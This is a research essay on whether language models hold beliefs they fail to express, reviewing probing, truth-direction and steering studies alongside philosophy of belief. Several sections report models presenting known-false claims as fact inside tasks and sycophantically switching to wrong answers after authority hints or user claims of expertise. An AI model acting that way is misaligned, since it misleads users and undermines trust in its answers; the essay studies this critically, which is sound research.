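People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried the equivalent on 16 open models by starting each reply with the first token of the correct answer. On English questions whose answers have at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

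A first token can also help a model guess the answer. A model that knows nothing about the 1900 Olympics might well guess Paris if told that the host city starts with "P". To distinguish guessing from knowledge, Sok and colleagues used questions where the correct start was not among the model's own likely candidates. They compared the correct start with an incorrect one of the same type, such as "L" for London, that the model had considered about equally probable. Both starts made the models abandon their original answers at similar rates (74 percent for the correct start and 78 percent for the incorrect one in Llama-3.1-8B). But the models continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

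So there is some recognition beyond the clue, but not much. Having Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the answer it scored highest helped about as little as a standard search method. The model was usually more confident in its own wrong start than in the correct one. A model that compares the two answers and still favours the wrong one doesn't look like someone who believes the right answer but can't find the word.

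### Where there is almost no gap

If models routinely had right answers that they failed to express, probes should be more accurate than the models' outputs on ordinary exam questions. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), cited by Rana, found almost no such difference in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained linear probes to read the correct option from the residual stream and compared the probes' accuracy with the model's own. The table gives the probe's advantage in percentage points.

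| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social sciences | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ, age (social stereotypes) | +9.3 | +29.3 |
| BBQ, religion | +0.7 | +10.6 |

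Park and colleagues found a gap of 2.5 to 5.5 points on reasoning tasks and describe the gap as widespread. But it was close to zero on questions that mainly test factual knowledge, even though the models had room to improve, scoring only 65 and 55 percent on the science part of MMLU.

The large gaps are on benchmarks where a probe can score higher by learning how the test works. About half of the BBQ questions do not give enough information, and the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in 13 to 27 percent of cases, while the probes, which had trained on the benchmark's correct answers, chose it in 38 to 51 percent. The probes may have learned only that "undetermined" is often right. A probe trained on TruthfulQA could similarly learn to avoid answers that sound like popular myths. Park and colleagues prefer the explanation that models override what they know because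 they tend to give definite answers. Their probes transferred to some extent between TruthfulQA and BBQ, which gives that explanation some support, but most transfers between benchmarks worked poorly. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) likewise found that error-detecting probes failed to generalise across datasets, although they also report models that encode a correct answer and consistently generate a wrong one.

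The near-zero results are consistent with the other findings if most of the gap is between recalling an answer and recognising it. A multiple-choice question puts the right answer in the prompt, so a model that recognises the answer can select it. When Rana added options to the questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly, the model chose the right option in at least three of four orderings for 60 percent of those questions. The figures were 54 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, 52 percent for Gemma-2-9B and 6 percent for Llama-3.2-1B. Random guessing would meet this threshold about 5 percent of the time, so the smallest model showed almost no recognition.

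Here too, reading the internal state gave no advantage over using the output probabilities. Rana ranked the candidate answers by the output probabilities of their first tokens. This ranking was about as good as the internal one at identifying which wrongly answered questions the model would get right when given options (AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.82 for the output ranking and 0.75 to 0.82 for the internal one). In these cases the right answer also appears in the output probabilities, usually close behind the wrong one.

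### False claims that models let stand

In the cases so far, the model fails to produce an answer, but a model can also fail to object to a false claim. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, compiled 300 requests that each contain a false claim. One request was to describe the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", though the car launched in 2012. Given that request alone, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out the error. When the user also said the text was for a literature review, asked for formal prose and told the model to stick to the outline, the model presented the 2008 launch as fact.

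All eight models in the study accepted some claims inside a task that they corrected when the claims stood alone. The share of these corrected claims that a model accepted ranged from 19 percent (Qwen3.5-Plus) to 90 percent (GPT-5.1). These rates overstate how often the models accept such claims, because a claim counted if the model accepted it in any one of up to ten versions of the task. In a separate test with one such version per claim, GPT-5.1 accepted 30 percent of the claims without hedging, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4 percent.

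Chen and colleagues argue that the model still registers the error internally. They compared 134 pairs of prompts in which Qwen3.5-9B corrected a false claim when it appeared alone but accepted it when it appeared within a task. The activations at the claim's tokens pointed in almost the same direction in both prompts at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means identical directions). The model also assigned the claim's wording about the same probability in both.

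But the order of the prompt nearly guarantees this result. In the paper's examples, a short sentence about the user comes first, then the false claim, then the instructions about format and scope. Instructions that follow the claim cannot change the activations at the claim, because attention never carries information backwards. Yet on average across six models, telling the model to stick to the task raised unhedged acceptance by 10.1 percentage points and a length limit raised it by 8.9, while the sentence about the user raised it by only 0.4. The activations at the claim would look much the same whether the model went on to treat it as false, true or irrelevant. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare the false claims with true versions, such as a 2012 launch, so the surprise they measured may have nothing to do with falsehood.

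Their steering experiment is more informative. From 30 other pairs of prompts, they calculated the average difference between the model's states when it corrected a claim and when it complied. Adding this difference as a steering direction at a middle layer raised Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate on the 134 prompts from 0 to 58.2 percent. In a trial on 20 prompts, the model corrected half with this direction and a tenth with a random one. The direction is the same for every prompt and cannot contain the launch date of the Model S, so when a reply gives the right date, the date must come from the model. However, the 58.2 percent includes replies that only express doubt, and nobody checked whether the steered model also began to dispute true claims. Steering also lowered the model's accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning from 77.6 to 61.0 percent.

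These cases come closer than the Volvo example to a belief that the model leaves unstated, because the model can state the correction when the request is simpler. But the model may leave the mistake in place simply because it is following instructions. The prompts include phrases like "no disclaimers needed", and a human ghostwriter with the same brief might knowingly leave a mistake uncorrected.

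### Whether a misleading hint erases the answer

Other researchers claim that the model does not retain the right answer internally at all. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models medical exam questions followed by a hint that someone thought a particular wrong option was correct. On questions the models had got right without a hint, attributing the hint to a board-certified physician cut accuracy to 15 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, 29 percent in Qwen3-8B and 34 percent in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student lowered accuracy much less.

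Joswin and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes to read the correct letter from the final position in prompts without hints, then applied them to prompts with hints. On the questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, probe accuracy in the late layers dropped from above 90 percent to about 5 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. They conclude that the hint erases the correct answer and replaces it with the hinted one.

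That conclusion is too strong. The model had answered all of these questions correctly without the hint, so the correct letter was also the letter it was about to output. A probe could score above 90 percent by detecting the upcoming output, and it would then predict the wrong letter when the hint changed that output. This would explain why accuracy fell below chance. The right answer might still be represented in a form that was absent from the probes' training data. To find out, the researchers would have to train new probes on prompts with hints and test them on new questions. They report no such test, and their nonlinear probe doesn't replace it, because it was trained on the same unhinted prompts.

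The question and its options come before the hint in the prompt, so the hint cannot alter the activations at those positions. Anything the model computed about the answer there remains, and the late layers at the final position could in principle retrieve it. At most, the hint removes the answer from the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

When Joswin and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, they found examples where a hint changed only the final answer and others where it changed the reasoning too. Given a hint towards option C, Gemma-2-9B still worked out correctly that a diabetic patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, but then chose C, which says that it would be high. On a question about a newborn whose nappies smelled of caramel, Qwen3-8B identified maple syrup urine disease when it had no hint, but with a hint it attributed the smell to phenylketonuria,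 which fitted the physician's answer.

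## When decodable information represents a statement as true

Suppose Premise 1 holds for the letter-counting prompt, so the model answers "1" while its activations encode the correct count, 3. Premise 2 adds that the model represents the answer 3 as true. An answer probe cannot establish this, however accurate it is.

The probes that Datta and colleagues trained may only be detecting a word's spelling, which doesn't mark the 3 as the answer to a question. A probe at the end of the prompt could presumably also decode the "1" just before the model outputs it, so anyone who says the model believes the answer is 3 has to explain why it doesn't believe the answer is 1. A 3 would probably also be decodable if the prompt only asked the model to suppose that the word had three i's, or reported a child's guess that it did.

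Probes can sometimes recover whole propositions, not just single values or concepts. Chalmers cites a method by Feng and colleagues (2024) that lists several statements true in a small described world, such as "Greg lives in Italy." But a model could encode such a statement in much the same way that a reader of a novel keeps track of where a character lives, without taking it to be true of any real person.

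### Information, use and the possibility of error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three conditions for activations to represent a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding presents these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

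Information has an exact measure. If Z is the number of i's and h is the activation vector, the mutual information between them is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the count before anyone looks at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction loss can never be lower than H(Z | h), so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. With three equally common counts, H(Z) is about 1.58 bits. A probe that always gave the right count a probability of 0.8 would have a loss of about 0.32 bits, so the activations would carry at least 1.26 bits about the count.

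It takes little for something to carry information. The printed word "distribution" contains everything needed to count its i's, and a powerful enough probe could extract that count from any activations that preserve the spelling. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which use random labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. It defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

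Hewitt and Liang tested probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the second probe can memorise almost any labelling, its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

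This control would add little to the letter-counting study, which tested its probes on new words. A control for a particular shortcut would be more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict which states from a written chain of reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well from a state's position in the chain alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen-2.5-7B, so they were detecting more than position.

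Researchers could do the same for letter counts by shuffling the counts among words that have the same length and ending. A probe trained on the shuffled counts could still use a word's length and ending. If a probe trained on the real counts were more accurate, the extra accuracy would have to come from the spelling of the particular word. That result would show only that the model's representations contain information about the count, not that they represent a statement about it as true.

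To test whether a model uses the information, Harding proposes an edit that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties unchanged. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in the expected way. For example, after "the man with the children", removing the information that the subject is singular should make "is" and "are" about equally probable. A switch from "is" to "was" would not count as evidence of use, because both verbs are singular.

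For the letter count, the equivalent test would be to remove the count from the activations and see whether "3" loses any advantage it had over other answers. Harding notes that it is less clear how much worse an output should get when the model was already failing. That problem applies here, because a model that answers "1" whatever the word can't give a worse answer. Only a small change in the probability of "3" could show that the model was using the count. Datta and colleagues did not isolate the count in their patching, since they copied in whole activations from prompts about other words or letters.

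Othello-GPT is a much clearer case of a model using decodable information. Li and colleagues (2022) trained this language model on lists of Othello moves without showing it the rules or the board. Probes of its activations then classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that a probe could in principle do this even if the model did not represent the board. The probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the position using rules learned during its own training. Li and colleagues ruled this out by editing the activations to change a square's colour, after which the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

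Without such an edit, a probe may be finding what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task.

Harding's test for misrepresentation uses a different edit, which moves the activations towards the true value of the property. If the output improves, the model had been misrepresenting that property. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activations to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to judge the sentence grammatical.

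This test is a problem for the argument for belief. If the activations at "distribution" already encode 3, there is no encoded error to correct, so the wrong answer must have another cause. The encoded 3 can then count as a representation only because of how such states affect the model's answers to other prompts. To show this effect, a researcher would need to find words where the encoded count is wrong, the model gives that wrong count as its answer, and correcting the encoded count also corrects the answer. Such cases would be hard to find in a model that nearly always answers "1". Llama-3.2-3B would be a better model to test, since Venkatesh found that it could count ten apples correctly when commas separated them.

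Because Harding defines representation relative to a task, a model might represent the number of i's in a word when it spells the word aloud but not when it counts them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general and therefore less explanatory. It also rejects the misrepresentation condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success on a task. The condition may be unnecessary for representations in general, but beliefs can be false, so a state that could never be wrong would be a poor candidate for a belief.

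### What gives a state its content

These conditions come from older theories about what makes an internal state mean one thing rather than another. Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main theories and argue that language models satisfy important conditions from each.

Informational theories start from cases such as smoke carrying information about fire. For Dretske, a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given the state and background conditions. Other versions require only that the state make p more probable. On these weaker versions, a successful answer probe is nearly enough to show that the model represents the count, but the model would then also represent nearly everything else that a probe can find. Dretske's stricter version has trouble explaining error, because a state that guarantees p can't occur when p is false. He proposed that the information a state carries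 at the end of a learning period fixes its content, so the state can be wrong later.

According to conceptual role theories, a state's content depends on what it does inside the system. A state therefore means that "distribution" has three i's only if it functions as that thought would. For example, it should support answering "yes" to "Does 'distribution' have more than two i's?" and "no" to "Is the number of i's even?" A decodable 3 that only slightly raises the probability of one token has almost none of this role.

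On teleological theories, what a state represents depends on its function. Toads' perceptual states represent small, dark, moving things because toads with states that responded to such things caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can take the place of evolution, because it selects weights that reduce prediction errors. If so, whether a state represents the letter count depends on what the state helped the model predict during training. Information about spelling would help with misprints, rhymes and words that someone spells out. A state selected for those purposes would represent spelling, and a researcher's probe that can add up the letters would not make it represent their total.

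On the same theory, a model might develop states whose function is to track what people tend to write rather than what is true, because training rewards predicting text and people write many false things. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

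### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann apply Harding's conditions to truth. The activations must carry information about whether a statement is true, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the model to mark a false statement as true. They suggest calling a representation that meets these conditions a belief. Truth probes provide evidence about the first condition.

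Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". They trained small neural networks, called probes, to classify the statements as true or false from the activations of Meta's OPT-6.7b. They trained the probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth to check that they had not just learned about one topic. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with the larger LLaMA-30b and got accuracies of 69 to 97 percent, depending on the topic and layer.

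They then added "not" to the statements. If a probe detects what a model takes to be true, its classification should change from true to false when "The earth orbits the sun" becomes "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows probe accuracy on scientific facts and on their negations. The last column shows results for new probes trained with the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies added to the training data.

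| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

Guessing would score about 50 percent. A probe that ignored "not" would score about 18 percent, because it would get a negation wrong whenever it got the original right. So the probes responded to negation a little, but not enough to be useful. Negating statements about companies similarly lowered accuracy from 72–77 percent to 43–56 percent, or to 57–63 percent with extra training.

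Adding more negations to the training data would probably fix this particular failure. But Levinstein and Herrmann argue that other properties will always fit the labels as well as truth does. Researchers can only use statements whose truth they are sure of, and those statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected whether a statement was both true and commonly believed would pass the same tests as a probe for truth. If some labels are wrong, a probe for what people believe could score higher than a probe for truth. For example, the original data includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is labelled true because it is commonly believed, although humans have more than five.

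A probe classifying a statement as true doesn't show that the model believes it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them or act on them.

### Looking for consistency instead of truth

Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs of statements in which one is the negation of the other. Call them x⁺ ("There are three i's in 'distribution'") and x⁻ ("There are not three i's in 'distribution'"). The probe gives each a number p between 0 and 1, and training reduces the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

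L_consistency = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every statement, so the confidence penalty discourages this. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 0.25. If it gives 0.99 and 0.01, the total is 0.0001.

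This also means the probe's outputs aren't the model's credences. Even if the model were only 60 percent confident in a statement, the probe would get a lower penalty for outputting 0.99 than 0.60. The penalties don't depend on which statement is true, so a probe that swapped true and false throughout would score the same.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80 percent and slightly better than those of the models' own answers. This suggests that the models sometimes represented a statement as true while outputting that it was false. But accuracy was only 62.1 percent for GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as the models in this debate. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA-30b with simple statements and their negations, the probes had very low penalties but were only 50 to 57 percent accurate. At the last layer, the average score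 was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones. The probes had mostly learned to detect "not", even though the researchers had normalised the activations to hide it.

This failure has a simple logical basis. For any property P, a statement x either is true and has P, or it is false or lacks P. The probabilities therefore always satisfy

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1.

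A probe for "true and commonly believed" can be as consistent as a probe for truth. Requiring the probe to satisfy more rules of probability would exclude some alternatives to truth, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that many would remain.

### Directions for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, added evidence from interventions. They found a linear direction that separated true from false statements across different topics and sentence structures. By shifting a model's activations along this direction, they could make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, at least when labelling statements. It doesn't show that the model also uses it when someone asks how many i's a word has.

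Bürger and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for the trouble with negation. They found two directions, one that separates true from false statements in general and one that does so for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones. A simplified version shows what happens to a probe that has seen only affirmative statements. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The probe picks up both directions, with strengths g (general) and q (dependent on negation), so its score is roughly

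t(g + sq).

For affirmative statements, the probe's output is t(g + q), which has the right sign. For negated statements, it is t(g − q), which has the wrong sign whenever q is larger than g. The probe then systematically labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direction that depends on negation explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general one about 10 percent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 percent, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated versions in layers 4 to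 10, but it classified them well by the middle of the network. This early-layer failure can't fully explain what Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they tested layers near the end of a 60-layer model. Their different model or non-linear probes may also have mattered.

Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, such as the statement that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. This makes their study especially relevant to letter counts. At layer 25, a probe trained on five-city statements reached an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on lists of two cities, where the model can just compare two facts, scored 0.57 on the lists of five. Similarly, probes worked well on arithmetic with one operation but much less well with two or three.

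A truth probe trained on facts about cities would therefore probably be unreliable for "There are three i's in 'distribution'", even if an answer probe can usually recover the model's letter counts. A low score would not show that the model lacked a representation of the statement's truth, since training a probe on the counting task raised the AUROC to 0.82. But that probe may be detecting something specific to counting statements that only correlates with truth. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the counting questions, so the results don't show whether the truth probes detected anything that the models failed to output.

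The prompt also affects the direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the one they had found for the statement alone. Perhaps the model evaluates a statement differently when asked to, or the probe may be detecting the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to output.

### Truth, agreement and recall

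Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how far truth probes generalise in Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on what the paper calls sycophantic lying, barely better than guessing.

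To create these cases, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after the user claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie, assuming the model believed its first answer. That assumption is questionable, because a person who defers to a mathematician may have changed their mind. If the model did something similar, it would represent its new answer as true, and the probe would be right not to flag it. We therefore can't tell from the score of 0.55 whether the probe missed a lie or there was no lie to find.

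Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all their datasets, and it worked well on every one, including the sycophantic cases. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specialised ones, and that training on a single kind of statement doesn't find the most general ones. They also found that probes trained on other kinds of truth transferred better to sycophancy in base models (0.74 for both the 70B and 8B models) than in the chat versions (0.62 and 0.59). Chat training seems to make the model's activations for sycophantic answers less similar to those for other falsehoods.

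The joint probe shows that one linear classifier can separate all the labelled cases, but the model itself may not have a single representation of truth. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specialised ones, and that only the specialised ones affect the output. They tested this by steering Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. Specialised directions raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by an average of 0.05, which multiplies the odds by about 1.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects were smallest on questions where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer, which matter most to the argument for belief. If the model has a suppressed representation of the truth on those questions, steering along these directions did little to bring it into the output.

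The fictional statements raise another problem, because the dataset labels "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. Probes trained on such statements also worked on facts about the real world. A direction that groups both kinds of statement together may be tracking what fits the texts the model learned from. Someone who knows the book agrees that Frodo carried the ring without believing that Frodo existed. A single truth direction can't represent that difference on its own, so something else in the model would have to mark the statement as fiction.

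In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned. Some false outputs come from strong associations in the training data. For example, a model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia because the two names often occur together. Cheang and colleagues found that the internal states behind such errors largely overlap with those behind correct answers, so standard methods fail to detect them. Errors that don't come from strong associations form separate clusters and are easier to detect.

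This is a problem for using activations to catch factual errors, but it does less damage to claims about belief. If a model believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, we would expect the state behind that answer to look like the state behind a correct one, because people's false beliefs also seem true to them. Harding's third condition requires such errors to be possible. But a model can recall a statement without taking it to be true, as the Frodo example shows. A state that reflects strong recall could accompany a belief, a remembered story or a cliché that the model is about to repeat.

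### Sentences the model never states

This kind of truth probe scores sentences, so to use one on the letter-counting model, a researcher would have to put "There are three i's in 'distribution'" in the prompt and record the activations at the end of the sentence. As with Gemma and "Volvo Buses", the activations it scores would exist only because the sentence was in the prompt. A high score would therefore support only the claim that if the model processed the sentence, its activations would resemble those for true sentences.

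Even the conditional claim needs more than one high score. The statements that "distribution" has exactly one, exactly two and exactly three i's are mutually exclusive, so at most one can score above 0.5 if the scores are to represent probabilities. A probe that gave all three a score of 0.8 might only be detecting their matter-of-fact style. If the statement that there is exactly one i scored highest, the model would be representing its own wrong answer as true, even though a different probe could still decode the correct count of three.

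## Belief as an internal state with a particular role

Suppose Premise 2 holds too, so some state inside the model represents "distribution" as having three i's. Premise 3 is that this state plays enough of the role of a belief. This premise is easiest to defend under theories that treat beliefs as internal states, because a believer then doesn't have to say what it believes. But the state must still have the right effects, and there is little evidence that the encoded count has them.

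### The belief box

Representationalism is the view that believing a proposition means standing in a particular relation to a mental representation of it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, used the metaphor of a "belief box". You believe that the shop is open if a representation of it being open is in your belief box, and you want it to be open if the same representation is in your desire box.

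Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) stress in *Against dispositionalism* that the belief-box metaphor implies nothing about how a mind stores its beliefs. A representation is in the belief box because of the role it plays, such as sending you to the shop when you need milk. So a researcher can't tell whether a state is a belief from its content or from the layer where a probe finds it.

That leaves the question of which role makes a state a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend psychofunctionalism, on which cognitive science settles the matter by finding lawlike generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. One of their examples is a 1959 experiment in which Festinger and Carlsmith gave people a boring task, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell others it was fun. Those who got $1 later reported liking the task more. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation, $20 was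 a good enough reason to lie but $1 wasn't, so the people who got $1 had evidence that they had behaved badly. This conflicted with their belief that they were good, and they resolved the conflict by coming to believe the task had been fun.

It is hard to know what would correspond to this in a language model. Nothing in the letter-counting results suggests that the encoded 3 and the output "1" put pressure on each other the way two conflicting beliefs do in a person. But the pressure in people comes from an unpleasant feeling, and a theory that required this feeling for belief could exclude language models no matter what they encoded. A fairer version of the theory would use generalisations about how models acquire, keep and revise such states, but researchers would have to discover these generalisations first.

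### Beliefs that never reach speech

On either version of the theory, speech is only one of the things a belief can affect. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people store beliefs in separate fragments, and that different mental processes draw on different fragments. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a nearby railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He could hold all three beliefs because he had never put them together. Similarly, a person with an implicit racial bias may have an egalitarian belief that guides what they say and a racist one that guides only other behavior, such as when they cross the street.

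This helps with Premise 4, since a wrong answer no longer counts directly against the belief. The model could have stored the right answer where the process that produces its output can't access it. But the biased person's hidden belief has an effect somewhere, and that effect is the reason for thinking the belief exists. A language model that only produces text can't reveal a belief by crossing the street, so if it believes that there are three i's, the belief has to affect its other answers, or at least the rest of its internal processing.

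Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish what a person has stored from what they can infer. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets has probably never stored the belief that there are fewer than 127, and on this theory they don't literally believe it until they work it out. The same distinction applies to letter counts. If the model's weights store only the spelling of "distribution", any standing beliefs it has here are about the word's spelling rather than its letter count.

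In people, reaction times can help separate recall from inference, because inference usually takes longer. That won't work within a single pass of a language model, because the model runs through the same layers for every question. The depth at which an answer first becomes decodable might be a rough substitute.

### Subdoxastic states

A lot of the information in a person's head affects what they believe without being something they believe. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives the example of grammar. Fluent speakers can tell immediately that a sentence is ungrammatical, presumably because something in their heads stores information about the rules, but most speakers have no beliefs about those rules. Stich calls states like these subdoxastic.

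In another example, the vision scientist Béla Julesz showed people two patterns of random dots, one to each eye. The patterns were identical except that he had shifted one section of one pattern sideways. People saw that section float in front of the rest or sink behind it. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but the people themselves couldn't report it and didn't know why the section looked closer or further away.

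According to Stich, beliefs differ from these states in two ways. The first is access. A cooperative adult who is asked about something they believe will normally say that it is true, and they can become conscious of believing it. The second is inferential integration. Almost any belief can lead to almost any other when combined with suitable other beliefs. For example, a linguist who believes that English has a certain rule, and that Chomsky is mistaken if it does, will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. An ordinary speaker whose brain merely stores the rule will not draw that conclusion, even if they also believe that Chomsky is mistaken if English has the rule.

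A language model's closest equivalent to access is the ability to report the answer. The letter-counting models mostly fail to report the count. But Stich, thinking of the repressed beliefs of psychoanalysis, says we might still count a state as a belief if some mechanism actively blocks access to it. Late-layer suppression sounds like such a mechanism, so the count might qualify as a belief.

The exception assumes an ordinary route from the state to a report, which something then blocks. Qwen2.5-3B shows little sign of such a route, since it answers "1" for almost every word and would be right by luck when a word contains one i. Venkatesh's apple-counting results fit the exception better, because Llama-3.2-3B could report the right total when commas separated the apples, and its errors shrank when Venkatesh replaced the output of one late MLP. Something may therefore be interfering with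 a report that Llama can otherwise make.

If the model gets the letter count right when told to spell the word out first, that does not show that it believed the answer all along. Stich discusses an experiment in which men found a photograph of a woman more attractive when the experimenter had enlarged her pupils, though they did not notice the change. If asked about the pupils, some might have noticed. Stich thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking for your mother's maiden name brings back a belief you already have. A model that writes out twelve letters and counts the i's looks much more like someone forming a new belief.

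### Is the number of i's odd?

To test whether the encoded count is inferentially integrated, researchers could ask questions whose answers depend on it. Whether the number of i's is odd is an obvious choice, but for "distribution" it is a bad one. The count is 3 and the model's usual answer is 1, and both are odd. Other questions can separate the two. The table shows what the model should answer if it relies on the encoded 3, if it relies on its usual 1, and if it relies on an encoded count that researchers have edited from 3 to 2. ("Distribution" has two t's.)

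| Question about "distribution" | Relies on 3 | Relies on 1 | Relies on an edited count of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the number of i's odd? | yes | yes | no |
| Does it have more than two i's? | yes | no | no |
| Does it have more i's than t's? | yes | no | no |
| Would one more i make three? | no | no | yes |

The edit matters because a model could get the first column right by going back to the spelling each time, without using any state that represents the total. If editing the count but not the spelling information changed all four answers as the last column predicts, the model would be using the count in several inferences, and the count would look much more like a belief than a stored rule of grammar. If the edit changed only the probability of "3" in reply to "How many?", the count would be part of a narrow process for choosing a number.

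Integration also means that other information can change a belief. A person can come to believe almost anything on good authority, but being told something doesn't change what their early visual system registers. To test the encoded count, a prompt could say that an old spelling of "distribution" had a fourth i, then ask how many i's that spelling had. If the encoded count stayed at 3, it would probably be tracking only the familiar tokens.

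Datta and colleagues asked the base models only for the count, so their results leave open whether the count enters into inferences. Some states in language models do. Zahedi and colleagues found that swapping the internal representation of Texas for that of California at the word "Dallas" changed the capital that Gemma named. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that truth directions play a causal part when a model infers one sentence from another, so shifting the premise can shift the conclusion. There is no comparable evidence for an overridden letter count. It may not even qualify as subdoxastic, because a subdoxastic state helps to produce beliefs, and later layers may not use the count at all.

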